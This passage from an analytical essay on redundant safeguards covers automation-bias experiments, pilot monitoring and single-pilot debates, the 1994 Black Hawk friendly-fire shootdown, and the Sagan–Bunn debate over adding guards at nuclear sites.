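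Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility missed more of the events it did not flag (correlation 0.44). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presents diffusion of responsibility towards a computer "team member" as one explanation, along with mental shortcuts and deference to an apparent authority. The correlation fits diffusion of responsibility, but the students reported their feelings after the task, and some may have been explaining their own mistakes.

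The aid still improved performance overall. Students with it averaged 88.7 correct responses to the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 events where it was silent or gave a wrong instruction. At the same rates per event, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on about a fifth of events. But that calculation treats every error as equally bad, and in an aircraft one missed warning can outweigh many small improvements.

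### Two people with the same aid

A second experiment tested whether another person would help by comparing 48 two-person crews with 48 individuals. The participants were again students, and all of them had the aid, which again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid missed, and crews did not do significantly better than individuals. Crews were also no better at rejecting wrong instructions.

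If each person independently missed 31% of the silent events, two people would together miss about 10%, or an average of 0.6 of the six events. Judging by the spread of the results, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large, but could easily have failed to detect one half as large. The experiment is therefore good evidence against full independence, but it doesn't show that the second person was useless.

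The design also gave the second person little chance to help. Only the pilot could respond to events, and the co-pilot had to solve 75 multiplication problems while monitoring. Someone absorbed in arithmetic will miss gauges even if they aren't relying on a partner or an aid. Real pilots also have other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, finds that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. But a trained co-pilot can decide which task can wait better than a student who has just learned the simulation.

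The Berlin experiments provide better evidence that people monitor automation less closely when they have a partner, because the experiments compared people who had the same tasks. Skitka's experiment suggests that ordinary instructions may not fix the problem. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor displaying the word "Verify" with each one significantly reduced errors. Explaining how people come to over-rely on such aids reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it had no effect on silent events. People who have learned to distrust an aid's instructions still need a reason to check the gauges when the aid gives no instruction.

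### Professional pilots who felt accountable

Professional training does not remove the tendency to rely on automation. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which almost every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA experiment in which two-pilot crews still made such errors, but the experiment had no pilots working alone for comparison.

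Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested whether making professional pilots accountable would help. Imposing accountability had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

That second finding came from an analysis after the experiment, so it doesn't show that feeling accountable makes pilots check more. Pilots who are careful by habit may also be the ones who feel accountable. The experiment seems to conflict with the Berlin results on individual feedback, possibly because professional pilots in an experiment already feel under scrutiny, so an added demand has less effect. Whatever the reason, an airline can't assume that announcing who is accountable will change how pilots check.

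Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots often remembered cues that had not been present. If an investigator asks a crew whether they confirmed a warning, the crew could therefore say yes and believe it, even though they had not.

### What training and guidance changed

Around 1980, after several accidents in which investigators found the crew at fault, the industry developed a form of teamwork training called crew resource management (CRM). Shively, Lachter and colleagues say it aims to make effective use of everyone and everything available to the crew, which includes asking other team members for their opinions. CRM makes questioning the captain part of a first officer's job. Airlines later extended the training to cabin crew and ground staff, and hospitals adopted it too.

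The NASA results and the London thesis suggest that CRM has not removed the effect of rank. They don't show that the training failed, because neither study compared trained crews with similar untrained ones. The gap between captains and first officers might have been wider without it. Dismukes and Berman feared that cost-cutting had turned some CRM training into a formality.

In 2003 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added monitoring to its advice on cockpit procedures, and many airlines changed the title "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring". The new title describes the second pilot's job, which should leave less doubt about who is responsible for checking. But the NASA flights took place after this change, and Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) concludes that such measures had not been enough. In 2013 the FAA required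 US airlines to train pilots in monitoring by March 2019.

The foundation's guide contains 20 recommendations. Airlines should define each pilot's monitoring duties, teach crews when a deviation from the flight path is most likely, and keep those periods free of other tasks. They should also review procedures that their check pilots are unwilling to enforce, since a rule that everyone ignores can make other rules seem optional. Dismukes and Berman suggest requiring the monitoring pilot to state the exact problem during an approach, such as "20 knots fast". This gives the flying pilot more useful information, and a first officer may find it easier to read out a number than to criticise a captain's flying.

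To support its advice, the guide cites a US study that found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of major airline accidents attributed to crew error from 1978 to 1990. Better monitoring might have prevented many of these accidents, but the study doesn't show how often monitoring fails, because it leaves out flights on which the second pilot caught the error and there was no accident.

Data from observed flights avoid that problem. Observers rated each crew's monitoring, and crews rated poor or marginal had three times as many mismanaged errors as those rated good or outstanding. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but an observer who has just watched a crew mishandle an error may rate that crew's monitoring lower because of it. Neither figure shows how much the recommended training improves monitoring.

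### The case for keeping two pilots

Pilots' unions want to keep two pilots in the cockpit as manufacturers develop aircraft that one could fly. *Aviation's Safeguard* (Freeze, 2022) sets out the position of the Air Line Pilots Association, a North American union. Its main evidence is a simulator experiment by NASA and the FAA, in which 36 pilots flew seven scenarios in a Boeing 737, some with a full crew and some with one pilot. All but one scenario involved a problem, such as a hydraulic leak or the loss of two generators. Pilots flying alone had a much higher workload and made more errors. They could cope with the emergencies but rated the workload and safety as unacceptable.

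Help from a pilot on the ground might not solve this. Freeze cites a NASA analysis in which a lone pilot with ground support had up to 24% more tasks during a diversion to another airport than a captain normally has in a two-pilot crew. A ground pilot looking after several aircraft would also be slower to respond if the pilot on board fell ill.

The union has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but its argument doesn't depend on pilots being good monitors. A second pilot can take over half the work in an emergency, or all of it if the other pilot collapses. The NASA study's low catch rate for small deviations is therefore a reason to improve monitoring, but a poor argument for removing the second pilot.

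Unions also oppose removing the second pilot for only part of a flight, such as the cruise. *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign statement from the ITF, an international federation of transport unions, calls for at least two pilots at every stage. If one pilot rested while the other flew, a replacement would still be available in case of illness, but no one would be continuously checking the pilot at the controls.

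In September 2026 the FAA withdrew permission to fly some older Cessna Citation business jets with one pilot. The exemptions had existed for about 40 years, and the decision affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the exemptions' conditions (Godlewski 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Business aviation groups questioned the decision and asked for the data behind it (Ryan 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). By October the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, supported exploring another way to approve single-pilot flights (Daleo 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

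The dispute has little bearing on airliners, which are larger and fly under stricter rules. Even for the Citations, a higher accident rate with one pilot would not by itself show that a second pilot makes flights safer, because pilots who ignored the conditions of the exemption may have been less careful in other ways. A useful comparison would need accident rates for one-pilot and two-pilot flights that were otherwise similar and flown by pilots who followed the rules.

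## The 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The people who were supposed to keep US fighters from attacking friendly aircraft worked for different parts of the military, from different bases and aircraft, and some of them couldn't hear each other's radios. They had less in common than two airline pilots, who work for the same company, sit side by side and follow the same checklists.

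The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, in which the United States and its allies protected Kurds in northern Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The allies banned Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel and patrolled this no-fly zone. Before the shootdown, they had flown more than 50,000 hours over more than 1,000 days without a major accident. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote afterwards that "a series of safeguards" should have made the shootdown impossible. His letter appears in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which worked for Congress. GAO interviewed more than 160 people to judge how well the Air Force had investigated the shootdown.

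### From the first radar contact to the missiles

That morning the helicopters flew from Turkey to Zakhu, a town just inside Iraq where the Army had a headquarters. They then left for Irbil, much deeper in the zone, carrying US and allied officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser. They reported their movements to an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracked and directed flights in the area. In the mountains their signals faded from the AWACS screens, and the crew later removed the symbol that marked them.

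Meanwhile, the two F-15s entered the zone to search it for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft arrived. Within minutes, the lead pilot detected a low, slow-moving aircraft on radar. He queried it electronically and got no lasting friendly reply. He reported it to the AWACS, and a controller answered that he had no radar contact there. After the pilot's second report, the controller had a contact but didn't mention friendly helicopters.

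The lead pilot flew past and identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Russian-built type that Iraq used. The second pilot, the wingman, made his own pass. The lead pilot told the AWACS that he was engaging, and each pilot destroyed one helicopter. All this took about seven minutes from the first radar contact, according to *Engineering a Safer World* by Leveson, the safety engineer who criticised the Swiss cheese model.

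### Who ran each safeguard

A mistaken attack had to get past several successive layers of safeguards. The air component, the Air Force-led staff that directed flights, ran some, and the Army and individual Air Force units ran others.

| Layer | Who ran it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Daily flight orders | Air component, with schedules from the Army | The orders gave no times for the helicopters, and the fighter pilots' summary left them out |
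| Rule that fighters enter first | Air component, with exceptions from the task force's command | Nobody told the fighter pilots that helicopters could enter earlier |
| Radio | Air component set frequencies; each service had its own equipment | Fighters and helicopters used different frequencies and largely incompatible radios |
| Electronic identification | Air component set codes; Army and Air Force crews used them | Helicopters sent the wrong code, and fighters got no lasting reply |
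| AWACS controllers | An Air Force wing based in Oklahoma | Controllers knew of the helicopters but gave no warning |
| Airborne commander on the AWACS | Air component | He heard the fighters' reports but did not intervene |
| Visual identification | Two pilots from a squadron in Germany | The lead pilot was wrong, and the wingman did not correct him |

The missing flight information did exist. Two days earlier, the Army commander at Zakhu had asked permission for the trip, and the general in charge of the whole operation had approved it. The approval went back to the Army but never reached the air component's schedulers.

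The electronic failure is harder to explain. For at least two years, the Army had received a version of the daily order that omitted the separate code for use inside the zone. The president of the Air Force's investigation board blamed the wrong code for the missing reply. But GAO agreed with a later Air Force analysis that the fighters should have received a reply whatever the code, at the settings the pilots described. The AWACS was receiving friendly replies from the helicopters at the time. Another, more secure signal gave the lead pilot a friendly reply for about a second and then stopped, and nobody has established why.

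These layers were far from independent. Poor communication between the Army and the air component weakened the flight orders, the radio link and the identification codes. It also led the pilots to expect any helicopter they met to be hostile, which weakened the visual check.

In an invented example, five layers each normally miss 10% of mistaken attacks. If the layers are independent, all five fail once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose that in one case in a thousand, a shared weakness raises every layer's miss rate to 70%. Each layer's average miss rate rises only from 10% to 10.06%, so testing the layers separately would probably not reveal the problem. But all five now fail together about once in 5,600 cases, or 18 times as often.

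### Two looks at the helicopters

The lead pilot flew past the helicopters at more than 500 miles an hour and had them in view for three or four seconds. He reported "Tally two Hinds", meaning that he could see two Hind helicopters, and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman looked for two or three seconds from further away and answered "Tally two". The lead pilot said he took this as confirmation, but the wingman said he meant only that he could see two helicopters.

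The wingman also said that he no longer needed to identify the helicopters, because the lead pilot had already told the AWACS that he was engaging. The officer who heard the criminal case against the wingman thought this order of events more likely, which would mean that the lead pilot's call had relieved the wingman of the duty to make his own identification. The investigation board had concluded instead that the lead pilot reasonably took the wingman's answer to mean that the wingman had also seen two Hinds.

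The usual account of the shootdown combines two conflicting stories. It holds that each pilot thought the other had identified the helicopters, which may be true. But if the wingman was right about the timing, the lead pilot committed himself without waiting for an answer and relied on the wingman very little. In later testimony, the lead pilot also played down his need for confirmation.

Either way, the lead pilot's call had primed the wingman, who told investigators that he "expected to see Hinds" because of it and saw nothing that contradicted it. The wingman was a lieutenant colonel who commanded the squadron, while the lead pilot was a captain. On airliners, the check was weaker when the junior pilot was monitoring, but here the senior pilot was monitoring and still failed to object, perhaps because the lead pilot is in charge of a two-fighter formation whatever his rank. Fighter pilots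 also kept radio calls as short as possible, which discouraged both men from asking what "Tally two" meant.

However, the wingman might have failed to recognise the Black Hawks even without a lead pilot to rely on. When the board had other pilots re-create the passes, they couldn't identify the helicopters or see any of the six American flags on each one. The F-15 pilots had received little recent training in recognising aircraft. In their last session before the accident, only 5% of the slides showed helicopters, and the Army had taken its photographs from the ground. None of the pictures showed a Black Hawk with the external fuel tanks that made it resemble an armed Hind. So the wingman's check had much the same weaknesses as the lead pilot's. It could still have prevented the attack if the wingman had said he couldn't identify the helicopters.

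### Responsibility on the radar aircraft

The AWACS crew had better information than the pilots. Friendly signals from the helicopters began to reappear on its screens about seven minutes before the shootdown, and were continuous for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together there for the crew to tell them apart. The board found no evidence that anyone had recognised or responded to the friendly signals.

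Investigators asked who was responsible for tracking the helicopters. According to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the mission crew commander replied "I honestly don't know". The senior director, who supervised the controllers, replied "No one is responsible".

The crew's individual accounts show how this could happen. One controller directed aircraft travelling to and from the zone, and another directed those inside it. Crews normally handed fighters over at the border but kept helicopters with the first controller, because most helicopter flights went only as far as Zakhu. So on 14 April, the second controller never spoke to the Black Hawks. Their pilots told the first controller they were going to "Lima", the code name for Irbil, but he didn't know what the name meant and didn't look it up, so he thought they were still near the border.

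The surveillance officer believed that her section tracked aircraft only south of the 36th parallel. The controllers believed that it tracked unknown aircraft everywhere, as Air Force regulations required. When the helicopters' signals faded, she placed an arrow on the senior director's screen to draw his attention to their last position. He didn't respond, and the computer removed the arrow after 60 seconds, so an unanswered alert looked the same as one that somebody had dealt with.

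The airborne commander, an officer on the AWACS who represented the air component, had the authority to stop the attack. The rules required the pilots to tell him when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft, but they spoke only to the controllers. He overheard them, and later testified that he had expected them to ask for guidance before firing. He also said he had thought "engaged" meant going down for a closer look. The board's legal adviser told GAO the pilots had reason to believe the airborne commander was listening. They may therefore have taken his silence as consent, while he took the lack of a request to mean that they weren't about to fire.

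Because this was the crew's first mission of a new rotation, two experienced instructors were on board. One was taking a break in the galley, and the other had gone to the back to nap. Leveson doubts their presence would have changed much, because leaving helicopters with the first controller was already normal practice.

All this testimony needs some caution, because the crew faced possible criminal charges and saying that no one was responsible could help their defense. But the confusion was probably real, since commanders began to define the AWACS crews' responsibilities more clearly within a day of the shootdown. The Air Force court-martialled only the senior director, and the jury acquitted him.

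### Snook's account of redundancy and drift

The best-known psychological explanation comes from *Friendly Fire* (2000) by Scott Snook, a US Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire. Snook examined the pilots, the AWACS crew and the wider organization. He attributed the pilots' mistake to an ambiguous view of the helicopters and to what they expected and wanted to see. He attributed the AWACS crew's failure to intervene to a weak team and to diffusion of responsibility, which he discussed under the title "When Everyone's Responsible No One Is".

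Snook calls the underlying mistake "the fallacy of social redundancy". Adding a second person to a task can make the first work less hard, which doesn't happen when a second pump is added to a cooling system. The AWACS carried a mission crew of about 19, several of whom could have warned the fighters. If Snook is right, having so many people aboard reassured everyone without making a warning much more likely.

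The argument is consistent with the Berlin experiments, in which people monitored a machine less closely when they had a partner. But the participants in Berlin knew exactly what they and their partners were supposed to monitor, whereas some people on the AWACS apparently believed that tracking the helicopters wasn't their job. Individual feedback, which helped in Berlin, won't help someone who doesn't know the task is theirs.

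Snook's other main idea is practical drift, which he defines as the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The AWACS crews' treatment of helicopters is an example. It made little sense to transfer a helicopter to another controller and radio frequency for a few minutes and then back. Crews saved effort by skipping the transfer, and on most days this did no harm.

Drift becomes dangerous when one unit relies on a rule that another no longer follows. The fighter pilots relied on a written rule that no allied aircraft would enter the zone before them. The Army crews had an exception to that rule for flights near the border, and on longer trips they relied on the AWACS to track them. They reported their route in code names because they thought the controllers used those names. Each unit could follow its own habits without noticing a problem because the danger came from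 its assumptions about the other units.

### How the gaps stayed hidden

These gaps were latent conditions, and each uneventful flight helped to conceal them. A wrong identification code did no visible harm as long as no fighter mistook a helicopter for an enemy. Missing flight times also caused no visible problem if the AWACS crew passed on the helicopters' positions, and the higher commanders thought it did.

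Even the general in charge drew the wrong conclusion from his own experience. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey, 2002) reports that he regularly rode in the Army's helicopters, and it seemed to him that the AWACS was following the flights properly. He also flew F-16 fighters and saw the helicopters' schedules at the F-16 pilots' briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received them. In fact, the head of that F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to obtain the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron, which usually flew higher, had not done the same. The F-16 squadron's sensible precaution therefore kept the general, who was best placed to fix the problem for every squadron, from noticing it.

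Although some of these conditions were hidden from the people who flew, others were known to people who couldn't get them fixed. Six months before the accident, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios only after the shootdown. The general had also asked for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff because he recognised a possible problem with supervision, but another commander refused.

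### Leveson's alternative

Leveson emphasizes control and coordination more than group psychology. In her model, an organization keeps a system safe by enforcing constraints, such as the rule that fighters must not fire on friendly aircraft. Whoever enforces a constraint needs the authority to act, an accurate picture of the situation, and feedback on whether the instructions work. She looks for places where two controllers' responsibilities overlap or meet, because each can easily assume that the other is in charge.

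The Army decided where the helicopters went, while the air component controlled their flights inside the zone. The two chains of command met only at the general in charge of the whole operation. A reorganization in 1991 had removed the officer who coordinated between them, and no one had taken over the job. Leveson calls this asynchronous evolution, meaning that one part of a system changes without matching changes in the parts that depend on it.

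Leveson also disputes several of Snook's explanations. Snook thought a broken console contributed to the failure because it forced the first controller to sit away from the controller responsible for the zone. But crews kept helicopters with the first controller even when the two sat together, and on 14 April he didn't know where the helicopters were, so he couldn't have told his colleague. Snook also noted that the crew had never trained as a full team. She finds this unconvincing as an explanation because experienced controllers and instructors were confused about helicopters too.

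Leveson's account seems to better explain why nobody was tracking the helicopters. The surveillance officer didn't know that her area extended north of the 36th parallel, and a stronger sense of duty would not have corrected that. Snook's psychological account may explain more about the final minutes, when several people could see that something was happening and none questioned it. But the evidence doesn't show whether they left the warning to each other or failed to recognise the signals.

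The two accounts also have much in common. Snook devotes a chapter to the failure to integrate the Army's helicopters into the operation, and his concept of practical drift closely resembles Leveson's description of crews adapting their procedures over time. Leveson's approach has its own weakness. It can accommodate almost any fact about an accident, and it produces a long list of things to repair without showing which mattered most.

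The military's fixes mostly aimed to improve coordination. Commanders put helicopter flight times in the daily orders, gave the helicopters compatible radios and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. They also made AWACS crews responsible for monitoring the whole zone and regularly broadcasting the positions of friendly helicopters. These changes seem sensible, but the Defense Department and the Air Force took hundreds of corrective actions, so no one can tell from the later safety record which ones worked.

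### What one accident can show

An inquiry into this shootdown can't show how often such safeguards fail because, like the study of major airline accidents, it leaves out the occasions on which they worked. Measuring diffusion of responsibility would also require a comparison with a smaller AWACS crew or a single controller, and there was none. Nobody was deliberately looking for gaps in the safeguards, as an intelligent opponent would.

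The operation's clean record before the accident was also weaker evidence of safety than 50,000 flight hours might suggest. *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* reports about 1,400 helicopter flights in the zone over three years. Even with no shootdowns in 1,400 flights, the risk could have been as high as one in 470 flights (at 95% confidence, treating the flights as independent). Most of those helicopters probably never came near a fighter pilot who was unsure what they were, so their flights didn't test the safeguards.

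Investigators can also find too many causes. An Air Combat Command official told GAO that the shootdown had involved more than 130 mistakes. But ordinary airline flights in the NASA study averaged 15 deviations, with far fewer people involved and far less scrutiny. Many of the 130 mistakes probably also happened on days without a shootdown. According to Leveson, the Black Hawks had often flown as deep into the zone as they did on 14 April, so the depth of the flight doesn't by itself explain why the safeguards failed that day.

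One of the layers had worked about a week earlier. F-15 pilots were preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft when the airborne commander on duty realized it was outside the no-fly zone, suspected a trap, and told them to stop. They ignored several calls, so he ordered them to return to their patrol point or to base, and they went back to the patrol point. The air component's director of operations then reminded the F-15 unit that the airborne commander's word was final. The investigation board took testimony from 137 witnesses after the shootdown but did not learn of this reminder, which shows that an accident inquiry can miss evidence about a safeguard that worked.

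## Adding guards at nuclear sites

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government and nuclear companies quickly added guards at nuclear sites, and experts urged Congress to go further. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) that this could backfire. Unlike the safeguards in northern Iraq, guards at a nuclear site have to stop someone who is trying to get past them.

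People usually argue for more guards by comparing them to backup parts in a machine, where each extra part lowers the chance that all of them fail. Sagan disputed three premises of this argument: that a new guard can't disable the others, that guards work as hard in a group as they do alone, and that managers don't take more risks when they feel protected.

### A guard who disables the others

A common-mode failure is a single fault that disables every component at once. Sagan gives the example of an extra aircraft engine, which can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop but can also explode and bring it down. In passages quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he assumes that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines too.

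*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives a similar example with deliberately unreliable engines. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten destroys the aircraft. Otherwise, the aircraft can fly on a single engine. The table shows the chance of losing the aircraft, first with Downer's figures and then with Sagan's 40%.

| Engines | 10% of failures are catastrophic | 40% of failures are catastrophic |
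|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 15.1% |

In both columns, a second engine makes the aircraft safer and a third makes it less safe. Boeing used this kind of analysis, with far more reliable engines, when it decided to give the 777 two. The effect is real for engines, but this example isn't evidence of whether guards fail in the same way.

Just as an extra engine can explode, an extra guard can be an insider who helps the attackers. Sagan's example was the assassination of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how she sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple in June 1984, and how officials put extra security staff at her home after death threats. That October, two of her Sikh bodyguards killed her.

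The murder is good evidence that a guard can be the threat, but poor evidence about the effect of adding guards. Bunn and Sagan describe one of the killers as newly added. But according to an article on Magzter, a digital newsstand, he had guarded Gandhi for ten months, and the other killer had guarded her for almost a decade. If so, both men were already guarding her before the raid and the reinforcements that followed it.

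Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. This figure does not account for the thefts that guards prevented.

An example from Sagan's earlier book *The Limits of Safety* is more convincing. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) describes how the US kept a B-52 bomber in the air over its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the radar went silent, headquarters could ask the bomber's crew whether someone had destroyed the base or the radio link had failed. Then the bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the base, headquarters might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked. The added safeguard created this danger in a way that few people would have thought to look for.

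### Guards who leave the work to each other

Sagan's second mechanism is "social shirking", his name for social loafing, which he applied to organizations as well as individuals. Like Snook, he noted that backup guards, unlike backup parts, know they have colleagues.

Sagan's example was witnesses to a crime. In it, a lone witness calls the police 75% of the time, and each additional witness lowers each witness's chance of calling by 15 percentage points. Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe* presents these figures as research findings, but Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, treats them as Sagan's assumptions.

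The experiments on staged emergencies and shared monitoring found an effect in the same direction. The straight-line decline is much less plausible, because it implies that nobody ever calls when there are six witnesses, while the street-camera recordings showed that someone usually steps in even when many people are present. Guards also differ from chance witnesses because watching for intruders is their job.

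The design expert Donald Norman suspected shirking in a case closer to a double-check. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed the craft. Norman thought fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the mistake. That is possible, but the reviewers may instead have relied on the same faulty drawings, in which case a smaller group would have missed it too.

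Norman added that when security measures get in the way of work, the most dedicated employees will get around them, for example by propping open a locked door. An extra layer of security can therefore weaken an existing one even if every guard is loyal and attentive.

### Managers who feel protected

Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people respond to better protection by taking more risk. He cited research finding that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles increased poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. Even if that is right, how parents store aspirin is weak evidence of how a company that runs a reactor would behave.

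His other example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986 because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described the second as a backup. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stop the first O-ring from sealing. Four senior managers at the company initially supported a delay. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring, but the cold had stiffened both.

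The managers' later testimony supports Sagan's account. One said that even if the engineers were right about the first O-ring, the second would seal. But we can't tell whether the managers would have insisted on a delay without a backup. Many people blame pressure to launch on schedule. Sagan rejected this explanation because officials had openly discussed the cold and followed the safety rules. But people under pressure can discuss a risk and still play it down. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead blamed NASA's procedures, which had gradually led engineers and managers to accept risky launches as normal. Sagan objected that this doesn't explain why nobody asked for more time.

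The Challenger disaster is reasonably good evidence that having a backup can lead managers to take more risks. Neither example shows that nuclear operators take more risks after hiring guards, and it isn't obvious that they would, since guards don't make it safer to run a reactor near its limits.

### Bunn's reply

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard University, agreed with Sagan that guards affect each other's performance, and added reasons why hiring more of them could make each less effective. Existing guards may have to work longer hours, managers may rush background checks and training, and companies may hold down pay. In interviews, guards at some US plants suggested that all of this had happened after 2001.

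But Bunn argued that Sagan had shown only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would fail to bring a substantial benefit, as Sagan had acknowledged. Adding guards can also reduce some risks. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, so a larger force could make each of them more willing to stay. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. And one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five, whereas an exploding engine is just as deadly on an aircraft with four engines as on one with two.

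Bunn then showed how much the results depend on the assumed rate of shirking. In all his models, a guard force succeeds if at least one guard does. The table gives the chance of success, calculated from his formulas.

| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points (Sagan) | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 5% | Guards start weak and gain from company |
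|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | >99% | 99% |

In Sagan's model, two guards are the best number and six are useless. If each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value, five guards are best and the decline after that is gradual. Bunn considered this more plausible, partly because many sites employ large guard forces. That is weak support, since Sagan's complaint was that officials add guards without checking whether they help. In this second model, 14 or more guards still do worse than one. With a 5% reduction, extra guards remain useful well beyond any number in the table. No public data showed which model was closest to reality.

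The models also assume that one effective guard is enough, which makes sense for raising an alarm but not for fighting off a group. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, said that redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, had little relevance to nuclear security. That is fair for a fight, where extra guards add strength instead of standing by as spares, but less fair for keeping watch, where each guard can leave the job to the others.

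Bunn wanted sites to collect evidence from exercises in which mock attackers test the guards. These resemble seeded tests in a hospital, except that the guards know when an exercise is happening, so they are unlikely to shirk during it. Exercises could still show whether a larger force coordinates well. Bunn also wanted people outside the guard force to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk.

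Bunn's argument about policy is stronger than Sagan's. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, similarly found that redundant parts rarely fail independently, but that adding one generally still makes a system less likely to fail. Sagan's warning is most useful to managers who would otherwise hire guards without asking what they would add. Ten years later, Bunn and Sagan jointly advised managers not to assume that more guards automatically bring more security.

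### A simulation of added guards

Because so little data was available, *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation. Insiders, the simulation's form of common-mode failure, made security fall as managers added guards. Neither shirking nor overcompensation made security fall by itself, but shirking wasted guards and made the insider problem worse, and overcompensation left the sites more exposed to insiders.

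An earlier version, which Ghaffarzadegan presented at a conference in 2007, includes the equations. In the model, two sites together need ten fully effective guards but have eight. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire more. If none of Sagan's mechanisms operates, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

The result for insiders follows almost directly from the assumptions. In the simulation, managers can properly supervise ten guards, and this capacity never grows. Each guard has a 0.05% chance of being an infiltrator when there are ten guards and a 1% chance when there are 12, and even a small expected number of infiltrators greatly strengthens the attackers. If the number of guards is held constant, simulated security is about 95% of the required level with ten guards and 55% with 12. Security recovers when managers expand supervision along with the guard force.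 Expanding both together is sensible advice, but it too follows almost directly from the assumptions.

The conclusion that shirking is merely inefficient also depends on managers hiring enough guards to make up for it. In the model, guards are fully effective when there are ten of them, 70% effective when there are 12, and at least 55% effective however many there are. Twelve guards therefore do the work of 8.4, and it takes about 17 to do the work of ten. A manager who had ten guards and stopped after adding two would make the sites less secure, as Sagan warned.

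To represent overcompensation, the model assumes that managers open new facilities when they feel secure and scale back when they don't. Scaling back keeps security from collapsing, but real managers might be slower to shut down a profitable plant. Even weak attackers eventually become a serious threat in the model, because managers keep expanding until their guards can barely cope.

The simulation shows that Sagan's mechanisms can interact, and that supervision may matter as much as the number of guards. It can't show how strong the mechanisms are at real sites, because Ghaffarzadegan had to choose the parameter values. The attackers in the model also never look for a weak point or decide to stay away.

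### What changes when an opponent can choose

If two drugs have confusing labels, both nurses checking a dose may miss the error, but only when someone happens to mix up those drugs. An intruder can look for a gap that several layers of security share and use it every time. Bunn notes that security is harder to design than protection against accidents and natural hazards, because an attacker may think of something that the designers didn't.

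Suppose a site has two layers and faces ten kinds of attempt. Each layer always stops nine kinds and always misses one, so it misses 10% of attempts chosen at random.

| The kind that each layer misses | Attempts chosen at random | Opponent who knows the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each layer | 0% get through | 0% get through |
| The same for both layers | 10% get through | 100% get through |

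Multiplying the two miss rates gives 1%, which is wrong in all four cases. The guards in this example never shirk, so individual feedback or a stronger sense of duty would not help, but giving the two layers different blind spots would. A hospital might reasonably tolerate a rare shared blind spot, because it adds only a little to the average miss rate when errors are random, but the same blind spot may determine whether an attack succeeds if the opponent can find it.

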